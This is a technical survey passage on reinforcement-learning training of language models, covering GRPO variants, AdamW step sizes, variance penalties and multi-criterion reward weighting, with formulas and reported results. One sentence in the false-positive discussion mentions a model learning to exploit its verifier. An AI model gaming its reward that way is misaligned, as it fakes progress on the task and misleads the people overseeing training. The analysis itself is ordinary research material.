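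| Size of the gradient | Movement in the same update | Movement in total | Later ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 5% shorter |
| 100 | 3.0 | 30 | 70% shorter |

Only a tenth of the movement happens in the update that used the batch, with half complete after seven updates and 90% after 22. If ordinary gradients are mostly noise, a typical step is about 0.23 times the learning rate, so the gradient of size 10 adds a movement four times as long. The squared gradient takes about 700 updates to lose half its effect. The model therefore moves too far after a very large outlier, then learns too slowly.

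Momentum also weakens clipping when a trainer makes several updates on the same responses. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves that Adam keeps pushing the parameters past the clipping limit, because its running average $\bar g$ still contains the earlier gradients. If the gradient vanished after a long run of equal gradients, the next three steps would be 90%, 81% and 73% as long as the steps before it vanished. The proof covers the case where the whole reward gradient vanishes. In real training, tokens that have not reached the limit still contribute to the gradient and may oppose this push.

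A larger batch does not necessarily shorten the steps. According to *Two Clocks* (2026), when the optimizer normalises its steps, the noise part of a step is the same size at every batch size, so the distance moved scales with the learning rate. Trainers often raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Under this rule, the paper predicts that making batches eight times as large will spread the ratios of new to old token probabilities $\sqrt8\approx2.8$ times as widely. Its measurements matched this prediction starting with the third update on each set of responses.

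### Mean reward minus reward variance

A simple way to set the step is to multiply the update by a number that rises with the batch's mean reward $m$ and falls with its reward variance $v$:

$$c=m-\lambda v\qquad\text{or}\qquad c=\frac{m}{\sqrt v}.$$

Investors use similar formulas, with variance as a measure of risk. There appears to be no published controlled test of either formula as a batch multiplier. The closest method is in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which scores the individual steps of a response and gives less weight to any window of three steps whose scores vary widely. This changes how responses compare with each other, so it provides little evidence about scaling a whole batch.

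If rewards are 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the batch reward variance is $m(1-m)$, so both formulas depend only on the mean $m$. The first formula becomes $m^2$ when $\lambda=1$, and the second is always $\sqrt{m/(1-m)}$.

| Mean reward | $m-v$ | $m-2v$ | $m/\sqrt v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.406 (the four-prompt batch) | 0.165 | −0.076 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
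| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 4.4 |

With $\lambda=1$, the batch with a mean of 0.8 produces a step 3.9 times as long as the four-prompt batch does, regardless of the quality of its rewards. Two batches with a mean of 0.5 get the same multiplier even if every group in one is tied and every group in the other is evenly split. The multiplier also doesn't depend on the number of responses. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the multiplier is negative whenever $m$ is below $1-1/\lambda$, and the update makes wrong responses more likely.

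False positives lengthen the steps. If the verifier in the four-prompt example also accepted 20% of wrong responses, the mean $m$ would rise from 0.406 to about 0.525 and $m^2$ from 0.165 to 0.276, while the reward signal would shrink by a fifth. A model that learns to exploit its verifier raises $m$ further, which lengthens the steps when they should be getting shorter.

The multiplier also adds noise, because $m$ varies by chance. With the standard errors calculated earlier for the batch mean, $m^2$ would vary by about 18% from batch to batch with 128 prompts and by 50% with 16. If that variation is unrelated to the gradient's direction, it raises the noise variance relative to the signal by about 3% and 25%, respectively. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly objects to dividing by a group's standard deviation, because an estimate from a few responses is noisy, and uses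 one standard deviation for the whole batch instead.

With graded rewards, the variance does carry separate information, but the first formula depends on the scale of the rewards. Rewards between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05 give a multiplier of 0.45. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same rewards have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5, and the multiplier is zero.

#### Penalising only the noise

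Scoring each response twice gives an estimate $n$ of the variance from random scoring errors. The trainer can then use $m-\lambda n$ as the multiplier, so that real differences between responses no longer shorten the step. If the judge's two verdicts differ on 6% of responses, $n$ is 0.03. At $\lambda=1$, the multiplier is then 0.376 for the four-prompt batch and 0.77 for a batch with a mean of 0.8. Batches with equal means can now get different steps if their scoring noise differs, but the easier batch here still gets a step about twice as long.

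Dropping the mean removes that preference. If $w$ is the average within-group variance, then

$$c=1-\frac nw$$

is the share of it that does not come from random scoring errors. This is 0.67 for the four-prompt batch and 0.88 for a batch of evenly split prompts. It is a better measure of how reliable the scores are, though it still treats consistent errors as signal. It also ignores the chance in which responses the model happened to write, which can make a gradient unreliable even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

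#### A multiplier that works the other way

*Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025), which trains models to search the web over many steps, multiplies the advantages by a larger factor when a smaller share of groups has mixed rewards. If the factor is exactly the inverse of that share, the advantages double in the four-prompt batch, where half the groups are tied, and grow sixteenfold in a batch where only 8 of 128 groups are mixed.

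The multiplier is meant to keep the gradient from fading without sampling extra prompts, which is DAPO's approach. But DAPO's extra groups add information, while the multiplier enlarges both the signal and the noise of the few groups that remain. Those groups may also be less reliable, because when a model fails nearly every prompt, a false positive is one of the main ways for a group to end up with mixed rewards.

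### A step size from the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio

The gradient signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) reflects noise from both scoring errors and random sampling. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) derives a learning rate from this ratio as part of a method called OBLR-PO.

Let $g$ be the true gradient of the objective, and let the batch gradient $\hat g$ equal $g$ on average, with total variance $V_b$. Assume that the true gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A step $\eta\hat g$ then raises the objective, on average, by at least

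$$\eta\,\|g\|^2-\frac L2\,\eta^2\big(\|g\|^2+V_b\big).$$

The first term is the gain from moving uphill. The second is the most that curvature can take away, and it includes $V_b$ because the model also moves along the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives the best rate:

$$\eta^*=\frac1L\cdot\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2+V_b}.$$

At twice this rate the guaranteed gain is zero, and beyond that the objective may fall. Huang and colleagues then replace $V_b$ with an upper limit, the variance for a single response divided by the number of prompts $B$, which gives

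$$\eta=\frac1L\cdot\frac{B\cdot\mathrm{SNR}}{1+B\cdot\mathrm{SNR}}.$$

The rate is half its maximum when $B\cdot\mathrm{SNR}$ is 1, and 9% of its maximum when $B\cdot\mathrm{SNR}$ is 0.1. Counting prompts instead of responses allows for the worst case, in which all the responses to a prompt share the same noise. If their noise is independent, the formula can set the rate too low by a factor of up to $G$.

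This result agrees with Suk and Duan's threshold. A noisy batch gradient is longer than the true one. After accounting for the extra length, the distance the model moves under $\eta^*$ is about $\|g\|/L$ times the cosine between the two gradients. In both theories, the model should move half as far when the cosine is half as large.

#### Estimating the ratio during training

A batch is usually too large to process at once, so the software adds up its gradient from $K$ smaller pieces. OBLR-PO compares those pieces. If each contains $n$ responses and has an average gradient $g_k$, the estimates are

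$$\hat V=\frac{n}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|g_k-\hat g\|^2,\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{SNR}}=\frac{\max\!\big(\|\hat g\|^2-\hat V/(nK),\,0\big)}{\hat V}.$$

The subtraction removes the length that noise adds to $\hat g$. Because $L$ is unknown, the trainer chooses a base rate $\eta_0$ to use in place of $1/L$, and keeps the final rate between fixed limits. Like the split-half test, the estimate cannot detect a consistent scoring error, which lengthens the step.

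#### Results on Qwen3-4B-Base

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, for up to 285 updates, using 32 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt. They used plain gradient steps without momentum. OBLR-PO combines the adaptive rate with a new baseline, which averages the rewards of the other responses, weighting each by the squared length of that response's log-probability gradient. RLOO uses the unweighted average. The last column shows the inverse of the SNR, so lower is better.

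| Method | AMC23 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | 1/SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 52.5% | 81.1% | 69.4% | 24.1% | 17,400 |
| RLOO | 47.5% | 83.9% | 70.6% | 23.8% | 16,700 |
| GRPO | 52.5% | 85.6% | 70.2% | 23.1% | 14,300 |
| New baseline, fixed rate | 55.0% | 85.9% | 71.8% | 25.7% | 13,400 |
| OBLR-PO | 57.5% | 87.2% | 72.2% | 24.6% | – |

The last two rows differ only in the adaptive rate. It raised the score by one problem out of 40 on AMC23, 1.3 points on GSM8K and two problems on MATH-500, and lowered it by 1.2 points on OlympiadBench. The table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, and differences this small could be due to chance. The adaptive rate also matched or improved the learning curves of GRPO, RLOO and ReMax, which uses the reward of the model's most likely response as its baseline.

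The SNR formula probably did not cause these gains. With 32 prompts and an inverse SNR of 13,400, the formula gives 0.24% of the base rate. The base rate was 0.01 and the lower limit was 0.007, so the rate would have stayed at the limit. The formula gives a rate above 0.007 only when the inverse SNR is below 14. Unless the SNR of individual updates was often hundreds of times higher than the reported average, the experiment mostly compared fixed rates of 0.01 and 0.007. A run at a constant 0.007 would show whether adapting the rate helped.

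### What AdamW leaves of a multiplier

With plain gradient steps, halving the gradient is the same as halving the learning rate. The two are very different under AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay that most trainers use.

Suppose a trainer multiplies every reward by $\varphi$ under Dr. GRPO. Every advantage and every gradient is then $\varphi$ times as large. Fontana and colleagues prove that AdamW cancels this almost exactly. The average gradient $\bar g$ grows by $\varphi$ and the average square $\bar q$ by $\varphi^2$, so

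$$\eta\,\frac{\varphi\,\bar g}{\sqrt{\varphi^2\,\bar q}+\zeta}\;\approx\;\eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\bar q}},$$

provided that $\zeta$, a small constant that prevents division by zero, is negligible.

There are exceptions. Fontana and colleagues note that $\zeta$ is usually $10^{-8}$, but that some reinforcement learning software uses $10^{-5}$. If a gradient of length 0.3 is spread evenly over 7 billion parameters, each parameter's share is about $3.6\times10^{-6}$. Halving the gradient then shortens the steps by 0.3% with the smaller constant and 42% with the larger. A multiplier, like a change of divisor, also shifts the balance between the reward and any drift penalty, and changes how often a cap on gradient length applies.

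AdamW cancels a change in the multiplier only gradually. The table shows the effect of halving the multiplier partway through a long run if the gradients otherwise stay the same.

| Updates since the change | Step length compared with no change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 700 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The steps shorten over the first few dozen updates as $\bar g$ adjusts, then recover over several thousand as $\bar q$ adjusts. A change that lasts for one batch keeps almost all of its effect, because it barely changes $\bar q$. The multiplier therefore sets how much each batch counts relative to recent batches, but has little lasting effect on step length.

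This makes the mean-and-variance rule even less useful. If the mean reward climbs steadily from 0.4 to 0.8 over 300 updates, the multiplier $m^2$ quadruples, but the final steps are only about 1.5 times as long as they would have been without it. Chance variation in $m$ from one batch to the next still has its full effect on step length.

Whether to scale the gradient or the learning rate depends on how long the problem lasts. For a single bad batch, scaling down the gradient is better because it reduces the batch's effect on that update and on all later ones. Lowering the learning rate for that update reduces only the first tenth of the batch's effect, since the rest arrives through $\bar g$ in later updates at the normal rate. For a lasting rise in noise, lowering the learning rate is better because AdamW eventually cancels a lasting change in the gradient's scale.

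AdamW already partly adjusts for gradient noise. If a parameter's gradient has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, its expected movement is about $\eta\,\mu_i/\sqrt{\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2}$, which shrinks as noise grows. Adding the OBLR-PO formula would partly correct for the noise twice, so the results with plain gradient steps may not carry over to AdamW.

Multipliers that differ between prompts still affect the update under AdamW, because they change the direction of the gradient. One example is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Ge and colleagues interpret as a separate step size for each prompt.

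### Smaller steps when a few responses dominate

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, scale the learning rate itself. Their method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), is for asynchronous training, in which some processors keep sampling responses while others update the model. Because neither group waits for the other, training is usually two to three times faster, according to the paper's ICML conference summary, but the responses come from older versions of the model.

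To correct for this, the trainer gives each response a weight $w_i$, its probability under the current model divided by its probability when it was sampled. These weights can become extreme for long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.5% more likely, the response gets a weight of about 147. A few responses can then dominate the gradient, which makes it nearly as noisy as one from a very small batch.

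VCPO measures this with the effective sample size, a standard statistic for weighted averages:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals the number of responses if all the weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single response dominates. In a batch of 64 with one weight of 20 and the rest equal to 1, the effective sample size is 14.9. Let $\rho$ be the effective sample size divided by the batch size, and $\rho_0$ its value when the responses are fresh. The learning rate is then

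$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\rho/\rho_0}.$$

The square root follows the common rule for Adam that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. In the example, with $\rho_0=1$, one response cuts the learning rate to 48% of normal.

VCPO also changes the baseline to the one that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient. This requires the norm of each response's gradient, which the implementation computes in a single pass. Each step takes 19% longer, compared with 100% longer for the simplest implementation.

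#### Stability and speed

In a run on MATH with responses up to ten updates old, the effective sample size collapsed first, then the policy moved sharply away from the one that had generated the responses, and accuracy fell. This happened even though the trainer truncated the weights at 8 and capped the gradient length at 1. VCPO remained stable in the same setting. With Qwen2.5-7B, it matched synchronous training, which always uses fresh responses, while using fewer resources.

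| Task | Synchronous | VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

On AIME 2025, the VCPO run used less compute than the synchronous run by a factor of 2.5, partly because it made 220 updates rather than 300. Compute per update fell by a factor of 1.8.

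Huang and colleagues tested VCPO's adaptive learning rate and new baseline separately on MATH-500. Each improved stability and accuracy over truncated weights alone, and the combination did best. A fixed learning rate one tenth as high also improved stability, but the model learned more slowly and ended at a lower accuracy. A tenfold cut is therefore too much, but this result doesn't settle whether a constant rate equal to VCPO's average would have worked as well.

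The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so VCPO does not adjust for noisy rewards. If every response is fresh, the learning rate stays at its normal value even when the verifier marks responses at random. The method also can't fully undo a bad batch, because the batch's gradient still enters AdamW's running averages at full size. VCPO suits the runs that Huang and colleagues describe, where the weights stayed unbalanced over many updates.

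### Weighting failures by how common they are

In *HPO*, Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) use batch statistics to scale only part of the update. On hard tasks, responses with negative advantages greatly outnumber those with positive ones. For groups of eight with a success rate of $p=1/8$, they calculate a ratio of 4.3 to 1. They argue that the many failures overwhelm the few successes, and that training should give the failures less weight.

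Their method, Hysteretic Policy Optimization (HPO), starts from Dr. GRPO's advantages and multiplies every negative one by a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It also replaces the division by each response's own length with a division by the average length. The adaptive version, A-HPO, sets the weight from the signs of the advantages in the batch:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{number of positive advantages}}{\text{number of negative advantages}},$$

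with a minimum of 0.4 and a maximum of 1. The four-prompt batch has 5 positive and 11 negative advantages, so $\alpha$ is 0.45.

The main test used TeleLogs, a task of finding the cause of faults in 5G networks, and the model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Method | Final reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |
| HPO, α = 0 | 0.71 | 16 |
| HPO, α = 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| HPO, α = 0.4 | 0.76 | 471 |
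| HPO, α = 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| HPO, α = 0.8 | 0.82 | 715 |
| HPO, α = 1 | 0.72 | 696 |
| A-HPO | 0.84 | 686 |

Giving failures less weight explains most of the gain over GRPO, since HPO with $\alpha=1$ scored no better than GRPO. A-HPO scored only 0.01 above HPO with the best fixed weight, so its main benefit is avoiding a search for that weight. The paper gives one score per setting and does not report how much scores varied between runs.

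On Countdown, Sana and colleagues compared A-HPO with GRPO for three models at two levels of difficulty. After 1,000 updates, A-HPO was ahead in four of the six comparisons, tied in one and behind in one. Its largest lead came early, when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the harder version scored 0.54 after 200 updates with A-HPO and 0.40 with GRPO. After 1,000 updates, both methods scored 0.58.

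When rewards are centred, the successes and failures in a group have advantages whose totals are equal in size. With one success out of eight, for example, the success has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the seven failures has −0.125. The argument that failures overwhelm successes does not hold in this case, because it relies on the number of failures and leaves out their small weights. A-HPO therefore shifts a balanced update towards successes.

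That tilt changes the relative weights of the prompts. Because successes and failures move the model in the same direction on average, the fraction of the signal that remains in a large group is $1-p(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.45$, this is 93% for a prompt with a success rate of 1/8 and 73% for one with a success rate of 1/2. Hard prompts therefore count for relatively more, which may help on a task that the model mostly fails. The danger is that the model's responses lose variety, as Decugis and colleagues found when successes dominate. The 16-token responses at $\alpha=0$ may be an extreme case of this.

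#### The variance-based version

Sana and colleagues also tested V-HPO, which sets the weight for each group from the standard deviation $s$ of its rewards:

$$\alpha=\alpha_0\left(1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\alpha_1}{(0.5-s)^2+\zeta}\Big)\right),$$

where $\zeta$ is a small constant. They treat low variance as a sign that the group's rewards are trustworthy, and then weaken the failures more. With their settings, $\alpha_0=0.4$ and $\alpha_1=0.01$, an evenly split group of eight gets a weight of 0.4 and a group with one success gets 0.12. A group with one failure also gets 0.12, because its variance is the same.

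By the same formula, a prompt with a success rate of 1/8 keeps 89% of its signal, while one with a success rate of 7/8 keeps only 23%, because most of what the model can learn from the second prompt comes from its rare failures. V-HPO also never gives failures a weight above 0.4, although the best fixed weights on TeleLogs were 0.6 and 0.8. It still beat GRPO there with batches of 1 and 16 prompts, but Sana and colleagues judged A-HPO the better compromise between stability and performance.

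## Penalising reward variance in the training objective

A batch multiplier such as $m-\lambda v$, where $m$ is the mean reward and $v$ is the reward variance, scales the model's update. Subtracting $\lambda v$ from the training objective makes training also favour responses that make the rewards more uniform. The multiplier uses the value of $m-\lambda v$, while the penalty uses its slope. Suppose $\lambda=2$ and a model answers every prompt correctly 40% of the time. The value is $0.4-2\times0.24=-0.08$, so the multiplier would reverse the update. The slope with respect to the success rate is 0.6, so training with the penalty would still push the model to succeed, but more weakly than training without it.

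### The reward that the penalty implies

For one prompt with expected reward $\mu$, the objective is

$$\mathbb E[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathbb E[r]-\lambda\big(\mathbb E[r^2]-\mu^2\big).$$

The $\mu^2$ term is not an average over single responses, so a trainer can't read a per-response reward directly from this formula. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, give a general rule for such cases: reward each response by the rate at which the objective changes as that response becomes more likely. For $\mu^2$ that rate is $2\mu r$. Apart from a constant, the result is

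$$\tilde r=r-\lambda(r-\mu)^2,$$

where the trainer estimates $\mu$ from the group and treats it as fixed.

With right-or-wrong rewards and success rate $p$, a correct response earns $1-\lambda(1-p)^2$ and a wrong one $-\lambda p^2$. The difference is also the slope of the objective in $p$:

$$1-\lambda(1-2p).$$

At $\lambda=1$ the slope is $2p$, so hard prompts count for less but the model still learns to solve them. When $\lambda>1$, the slope is negative for any $p$ below $\tfrac12(1-1/\lambda)$. At $\lambda=2$, for example, the penalty pushes any success rate below 0.25 towards zero. The objective is then $2p^2-p$, which has the same value for certain failure as for a success rate of one half.

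The third prompt in the four-prompt batch had one correct response out of eight. At $\lambda=2$ and without division by the standard deviation, that response gets an advantage of −0.44 and each wrong one gets +0.06, so training pushes down the probability of the only correct response.

Graded rewards have a similar problem. The modified reward $\tilde r$ peaks when the original reward is $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean, then falls. With $\lambda=2$, a response that scores 0.5 above the mean gets no more modified reward than an average one. If the original rewards lie between 0 and 1, keeping $\lambda$ at or below 0.5 ensures that a better response never gets a lower modified reward than a worse one.

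Penalising the variance of the whole batch replaces $\mu$ with the batch mean $m$. For right-or-wrong rewards, the gap between right and wrong responses is then $1-\lambda(1-2m)$ for every prompt, so the penalty multiplies the whole update by this factor. At $\lambda=2$, the factor is 0.625 for the four-prompt batch. It becomes negative, reversing the update, if the batch mean falls below 0.25.

#### How group normalisation weakens the penalty

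GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the penalty's effect. When a group contains only two distinct rewards, standardising them gives the same advantages however far apart they are. The penalty therefore changes nothing while the higher reward stays higher, and reverses the sign of every advantage if it becomes the lower one. In groups of eight with right-or-wrong rewards, any $\lambda$ below 4/3 leaves the advantages unchanged. At $\lambda=2$, the advantage of a lone success changes from +2.65 to −2.65, and in a group with two successes all the rewards become equal.

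Subtracting the group mean (centring) also weakens the penalty, even without the division. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that centring changes the objective when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group. Centring subtracts part of the response's effect on the other rewards, whereas the true gradient adds that effect. The table uses their result to show how much of the intended $\lambda$ remains on average for three ways of coding the penalty.

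| Penalty subtracted from each reward | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's variance, the same for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the mean squared distance from the other rewards | 0 | 1/3 | 3/7 |
| Squared distance from the group mean | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

In groups of eight responses, a nominal $\lambda$ of 2 can therefore act like 0, 0.86 or 1.5, and only 1.5 reverses any prompts. Except in groups of two, a trainer can correct the versions that give 0.86 and 1.5 by raising $\lambda$ in proportion.

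Gao and colleagues tested the effect with rewards for varied answers, using a 9-billion-parameter model and opinion-survey questions. With two responses per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, and the squared error against the human distribution of answers rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the group's mean reward. It lowered the error to 0.08.

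### When consistency is worth paying for

The mean-variance objective comes from Markowitz's theory of investment portfolios and has a long history in reinforcement learning. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for industrial control, where a process that performs well on average but is sometimes unstable can damage equipment. In a case study on making superconductors, the paper's method cut the variability of the product's critical current by 74%.

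Right-or-wrong rewards give no comparable reason to penalise variance. A model that always succeeds already has the highest mean and no variance, so the penalty adds nothing there, and it can create a false optimum where the model always fails. The penalty is easier to justify for graded rewards when a bad response does more harm than an excellent one does good. A model that always scores 0.7 has a lower mean than one that scores 0.5 and 1.0 equally often, but at $\lambda=1$ its objective value is slightly higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.69.

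A penalty applied from the start of training can also slow learning, since rewards with little variance give small gradients. Low variance can slow learning even with the true reward. Razin and colleagues found that, within a limited training budget, a model sometimes learned more from an imperfect reward model than from the true reward.

Methods that describe themselves as variance-aware often measure something other than the spread of rewards across responses.

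| What varies | What it reflects | What a penalty does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of different responses to one prompt | Differences in quality, plus scoring noise | Reduces the contrast that the model learns from |
| Repeated or ensemble scores of one response | The scorer's uncertainty | Limits the influence of unreliable scores |
| One response's scores on several criteria | Uneven quality | Keeps a strong score from making up for a weak one |

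### Uncertainty about one response

If several reward models score the same response differently, at least some are wrong, so penalising this variance need not penalise real differences in quality between responses. Early methods subtracted a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, instead used the uncertainty to set how far the language model may drift from its reference copy. They trained ten reward models of the same design on about 50,000 preference pairs and measured uncertainty as the variance of the ten scores. In a simulation, their method helped when some scores were much noisier than others, but made little difference when all were about equally noisy.

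Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, put this into a variance-aware version of PPO. Each response earns

$$\hat R(y)-\beta\,\sigma^2(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\hat R$ is the estimated reward, $\sigma^2$ its variance, and $\pi_0$ the reference policy. Training settles when every response earns the same amount $c$, which gives

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(y)-c}{\beta\,\sigma^2(y)}\right).$$

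The paper's formula omits $c$, so adding a constant to every reward would wrongly change the final policy. With $\beta=1$, a response that scores 1 above $c$ becomes 2.7 times as likely if its variance is 1, but only 1.3 times as likely if its variance is 4. For the same two variances, a response that scores 1 below $c$ falls to 0.37 and 0.78 of its original probability, respectively. Uncertain responses therefore stay near their starting probability, whereas subtracting the variance from the reward would push them down. Pan and colleagues' uncertainty-weighted advantages work similarly, but they shrink the update instead of strengthening the drift penalty.

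Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the new version in each of seven settings. Average rewards were nearly the same, but their variance across policies was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the new version. The share of policies that ended up worse than the reference fell in all seven settings, including from 29% to 5% for GPT-2 with the ten-model ensemble. They call all seven reductions significant, but with 80 policies per group, three of them (48% to 41%, and 29% to 24% twice) could easily be due to chance.

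The experiments don't show that the variance of each score matters. Ordinary PPO used a drift penalty of strength 1 for every response. In six settings, a language model gave each response a range of scores between 1 and 100. A range 10 points wide has a variance of 8.3, which makes the penalty 8.3 times as strong. Policies that stay closer to the reference also vary less, so the comparison needs a third group with a uniform penalty of the same average strength.

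### Uneven scores across criteria

When a judge scores a response on several criteria, the trainer has to combine the scores. A method called GDPO standardises each criterion separately within the group and averages the results, so an excellent score for style can hide a failure on safety. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, replace the average with a soft minimum. If $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$ are one response's standardised scores on $M$ criteria, its advantage before a final batch-wide normalisation is

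$$A=-\frac1\kappa\log\!\Big(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-\kappa Z_j}\Big)\;\approx\;\bar Z-\frac\kappa2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z).$$

The approximation holds when $\kappa$ times the differences between the criteria's scores is small. As $\kappa$ grows, the formula's result moves from the average score towards the lowest. A response with scores of 1, 1 and −2 has an average of zero, but RVPO gives it −1.00 at $\kappa=1$.

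The soft minimum also ensures that improving any criterion always raises the total, whereas a plain variance penalty can make the total fall. If the advantage is $\bar Z-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ with $\beta=1$, improving a criterion that is already more than 0.5 above the response's average lowers the total.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical prompts with 5 to 17 criteria each, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions graded by rubric. They tested each run six times over 300 steps. The table shows the best and final scores, averaged over five training seeds.

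| Method | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| GRPO, weighted sum | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| GDPO | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Lowest score only | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Plain variance penalty | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
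| RVPO | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

RVPO's clearest advantage was that it lost less performance late in training. At 14B, its final score was 0.175 above GDPO's, about four standard errors. The best scores were much closer together, and RVPO led the version of GRPO that uses one overall score by only 0.012, which could be chance.

Montero and colleagues chose $\kappa$ by comparing single 7B runs on the same benchmark. The schedule they picked, which rises from 0.5 to 2, finished at 0.204 in that search but averaged 0.152 over the five seeds. A schedule from 1 to 2 finished at zero. GDPO might also do better with working priority weights. Standardising a yes-or-no criterion cancels any weight applied beforehand, so the GDPO and RVPO runs in the table both treated essential and optional criteria alike. A single 7B GDPO run that applied the weights after standardising finished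 at 0.213, slightly above the 0.204 from RVPO's single run.

RVPO's scores are relative to the group, so it amplifies rare failures on easy criteria and dampens rare successes on hard ones. Suppose one response in 16 fails a criterion that all the others meet, and is average on four other criteria. Its standardised score on the failed criterion is −3.87, and its advantage at $\kappa=1$ is −2.34, compared with −0.77 under GDPO. If it is instead the only response to meet the criterion, its advantage is 0.22, compared with 0.77 under GDPO. RVPO therefore does not necessarily focus on the criterion the model finds hardest. In runs with the 3B model, the weakest criterion received only 1.01 times the weight it would get under equal weighting.

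A noisy judge can also receive extra weight. When Montero and colleagues flipped half of the verdicts on one criterion at random, that criterion's weight rose to 1.19 times an equal share under RVPO and 2.10 times when only the lowest score counted. HealthBench scores barely changed. The researchers did not test errors that the model could learn to exploit.

### More weight for criteria that vary

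Other methods give *more* weight to a criterion when its rewards vary across responses. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, multiply each criterion's standardised advantage $A_k$ by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ within the group. With fixed weights $w_k$,

$$A_{\text{DVAO}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\sigma_kA_k}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}=\frac{\sum_k w_k(r_k-\bar r_k)}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}.$$

The multiplication cancels the standardisation, so within a group DVAO ranks responses exactly as a weighted sum of the raw rewards would. It differs from GRPO on that sum only in the divisor, which is larger in DVAO unless the criteria are perfectly correlated. DVAO therefore makes smaller updates than GRPO from groups where the criteria conflict. With two equally weighted, equally variable criteria, its advantages are 71% as large as GRPO's if the criteria are uncorrelated, and 50% as large if their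 correlation is −0.5.

The next table compares the two methods. Compliance means keeping within a length limit in mathematics and using the right format in tool use.

| Model and task | Accuracy, summed rewards | Accuracy, DVAO | Compliance, summed rewards | Compliance, DVAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 39.0% | 42.2% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 46.3% | 47.5% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
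| Qwen2.5-3B, tool use | 51.0% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 58.4% | 63.0% | 76.4% | 79.2% |

DVAO did better in every row, though the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs.

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, weight each criterion by its standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean. They argue that once a model has mastered a criterion, the remaining variation is mostly noise. In their example, rewards on one criterion stay near 1 with random differences of 0.03, while rewards on another are zero except for 0.04 on one response. If the two rewards are simply added, noise in the first can cancel the 0.04, which is the first sign of progress on the second. SAW would give the second criterion about 99% of the weight.

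SAW raised accuracy on a tool-use benchmark by only 0.1 to 1.0 points over GRPO and GDPO, and on summaries it added only 0.6 and 0.3 points out of 20. He and colleagues tested only two criteria at a time. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) found a larger difference when rewarding a reasoning model for both correct and short answers, with correctness of 0.510 for SAW and 0.296 for GRPO. The GRPO runs also had a format reward and a drift penalty, so the weighting may not explain the whole gap.

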